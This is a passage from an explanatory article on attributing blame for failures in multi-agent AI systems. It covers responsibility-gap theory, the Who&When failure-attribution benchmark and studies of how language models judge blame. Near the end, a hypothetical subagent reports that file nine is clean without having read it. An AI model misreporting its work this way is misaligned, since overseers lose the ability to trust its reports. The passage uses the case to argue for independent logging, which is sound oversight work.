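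The reverse problem is an outcome for which nobody is responsible. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) describe a nuclear missile that launches only if the President authorises it and two officers then turn their keys simultaneously. If the missile launches, all three are responsible, because each could have stopped it. If the President authorises the launch but an officer doesn't turn a key, nobody is responsible, because neither officer could have guaranteed a launch alone. For yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows the earlier moves, Naumov and Tao prove that somebody is always responsible if and only if the procedure is an elected dictatorship.

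The two definitions can give opposite answers. In the example where A and B had to rename a function in two files, the program crashes if A renames it and B doesn't. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, both agents have a degree of responsibility of 1, because either could have avoided the crash by doing the opposite. By Naumov and Tao's test, neither is responsible if they acted at the same time, because neither had an option that was safe whatever the other did. If B acts second and can see A's change, B alone is responsible, because B could have matched it.

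Responsibility can be clearer when agents act in turn. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, discuss three polluting factories and conclude that simultaneous decisions are probably the worst option for enforcing individual responsibility.

Delegation doesn't necessarily remove responsibility either. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can determine the result alone, but the dean could have decided the question, so the dean is responsible however the committee votes. An orchestrator is in the same position when it hands three subagents a decision it could have made itself.

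An agent may have an option that would prevent the outcome but be unable to tell which option it is. Somebody who draws the short one of two hidden straws could have avoided it by choosing the other, but had no way to know that. Researchers therefore usually also require that the agent knew how to prevent the outcome.

### Finding the error in a recorded run

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model can identify which agent caused a failure by reading the log. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems had to answer real-world questions that required skills such as web search. An algorithm designed most of the systems, using GPT-4o agents, and people designed one, the five-agent Magentic-One.

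Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They looked for a *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run had several, they chose the earliest. The experts divided up the logs and marked the labels they were unsure about, between 15% and 30% for each expert. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and checked one another's work. This took them about 84 hours in total.

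Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same job in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. These are the averages over both kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
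| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o name the agent that caused the failure, but with this method it named the right step less often than guessing would. The best method for finding the step beat guessing by less than 3 percentage points. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

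GPT-4o was better at finding the step that caused a failure in the Magentic-One logs when it combined two methods. It first read the whole log to name an agent, then went through only that agent's steps. It found the right step 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for reading step by step alone, but used nearly nine times as many tokens as reading the log once. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, weren't consistently better than GPT-4o.

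The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. On the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failure. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first.

These figures describe models from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't measure what current systems can do. Researchers have continued to work on the problem. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026), for instance, cites a later attribution method called RAFFLES.

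Even with better models, the labels would leave out later mistakes that contributed to a failure. If C misses the bug at step 20 and B fails to catch C's mistake at step 35, correcting either would have prevented the failure, but the benchmark counts only C as the right answer. The earliest error is a sensible place to start repairs, but using it to assign responsibility favours agents that act late, including every agent whose job is to check earlier work.

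### Separate rules for success and failure

Yang and colleagues, whose replay method appeared earlier, propose different training signals for successful and failed runs. After a success, each agent gets its Shapley value, which the program then divides among the agent's messages. After a failure the score is zero, so the Shapley values must also add up to zero, and they can penalise an agent that tried to repair the damage along with the one that caused it. The proposal therefore replaces them with a search for the first error:

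1. A judge looks at the beginning of the run, up to some message, and decides whether the team is still on track. By repeatedly halving the range, the program finds the first harmful message. A run of 100 messages takes about seven checks.
2. A second judge reads the later messages and marks those that tried to bring the team back on track, so that training doesn't punish them.
3. The program pairs the harmful message with a better alternative, and training teaches the agent to prefer the alternative.

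As with the replay method, Yang and colleagues report no experiments, and their argument has gaps. Repeated halving is reliable only if a team that goes off track stays off track. Suppose a run has eight messages, the third is harmful, the fourth repairs the damage and the seventh ruins the run for good. The search checks the run after message four, finds it on track, and ends at message seven. It therefore misses the first error, at message three, although message seven may be the more useful answer.

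The rule for successes also has a problem, because the rewards for an agent's messages don't always add up to its Shapley value, although Yang and colleagues claim they do. A judge labels each message +1 if it advances the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it works against it and 0 if it does neither. If an agent with a Shapley value of 30 sends three messages labelled +1, +1 and −1, the formula gives rewards of 10, 10 and −10, which add up to only 10. The rewards add up to the Shapley value only if the agent has at least one message labelled +1 and none labelled −1.

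### Language models as judges of responsibility

A judge that reads logs also needs a standard of responsibility, and language models may not use the same one as people. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues at Harvard and Stanford compared how models and people assign responsibility in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*.

The researchers described a game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant has a strength from 1 to 10 and an effort, which is the percentage of that strength they use. Strength multiplied by effort gives force, and the pair succeeds if their combined force is at least the weight of the box. In 55 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 rated each contestant's blame for a failure or credit for a success from 0 to 10. In a second experiment, the models gave each contestant a bonus on the same scale.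 The researchers compared these ratings with people's answers from earlier studies. In the table, 1 means a perfect correlation with people's ratings and 0 means no correlation.

| Model | Blame for failure | Credit for success | Bonus after failure | Bonus after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

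The models' ratings matched people's much more closely for credit than for blame. To find out why, Xiang and colleagues compared the ratings with seven simple cognitive models, each a formula for how somebody might judge. Suppose the box weighs 8, A has a strength of 10 and uses 30% of it, and B has a strength of 3 and uses all of it. Each produces a force of 3, and the lift fails. A formula based only on force gives them equal blame. One based on effort gives A more. A counterfactual formula does too, because the lift would have succeeded if A had used at least half its strength, while B could not have lifted any harder.

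The force formula fitted all three language models best overall. An average of the effort and counterfactual formulas best fitted people's judgments of blame and credit, with correlations of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. The effort formula alone fitted their bonuses even more closely, at 0.98 and 0.97.

In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues repeated the responsibility experiment with ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Force best fitted the judgments of most models, which again differed from people's mainly on failures. Larger models judged failures more like people did, but force usually still fitted their judgments best. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so a developer would need to repeat the test before assuming that a current model judges the same way.

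Whether a judge should copy people depends on the purpose. A manager may use effort to judge whether a colleague is willing to help, but willingness matters less when a developer can replace an agent. Still, a judge that looks only at output would miss information that helps the developer choose a fix. C needs a stronger model if it read file nine carefully and wasn't capable of spotting the bug, but it may only need clearer instructions if it could have spotted the bug and never opened the file.

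### What the record must contain

A transcript of the agents' messages isn't enough to apply these definitions. The experts who labelled Who&When sometimes had to visit the websites that an agent had used, to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. For the bug in file nine, a useful record would include the following:

| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
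|---|---|---|
| Who had which task | C had to review file nine, and B had to check C's review | Separates an omission from work that was never C's job |
| What each agent had read before it acted | The orchestrator's message that nobody else would read the file | Shows what C knew or should have known |
| What each agent could have done | C's permissions, tools and remaining token budget | Shows whether C could have opened the file |
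| Actions and their results, in order | C's file accesses, and the time at which it marked the file as clean | Shows which error came first, and whether C read the file |
| A way to test the outcome | An input that triggers the bug | Lets the developer correct one action, rerun the job and see whether it still fails |

The system should record these things itself, because C would report that file nine was clean. It also has to record messages that an agent sent but nobody received. If B warned C about the file and the warning never arrived, C isn't to blame for not acting on it.

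If the record shows that no subagent was assigned to read file nine, the developer can stop looking for a subagent at fault and should instead check the orchestrator that divided the files, or the instruction it received.
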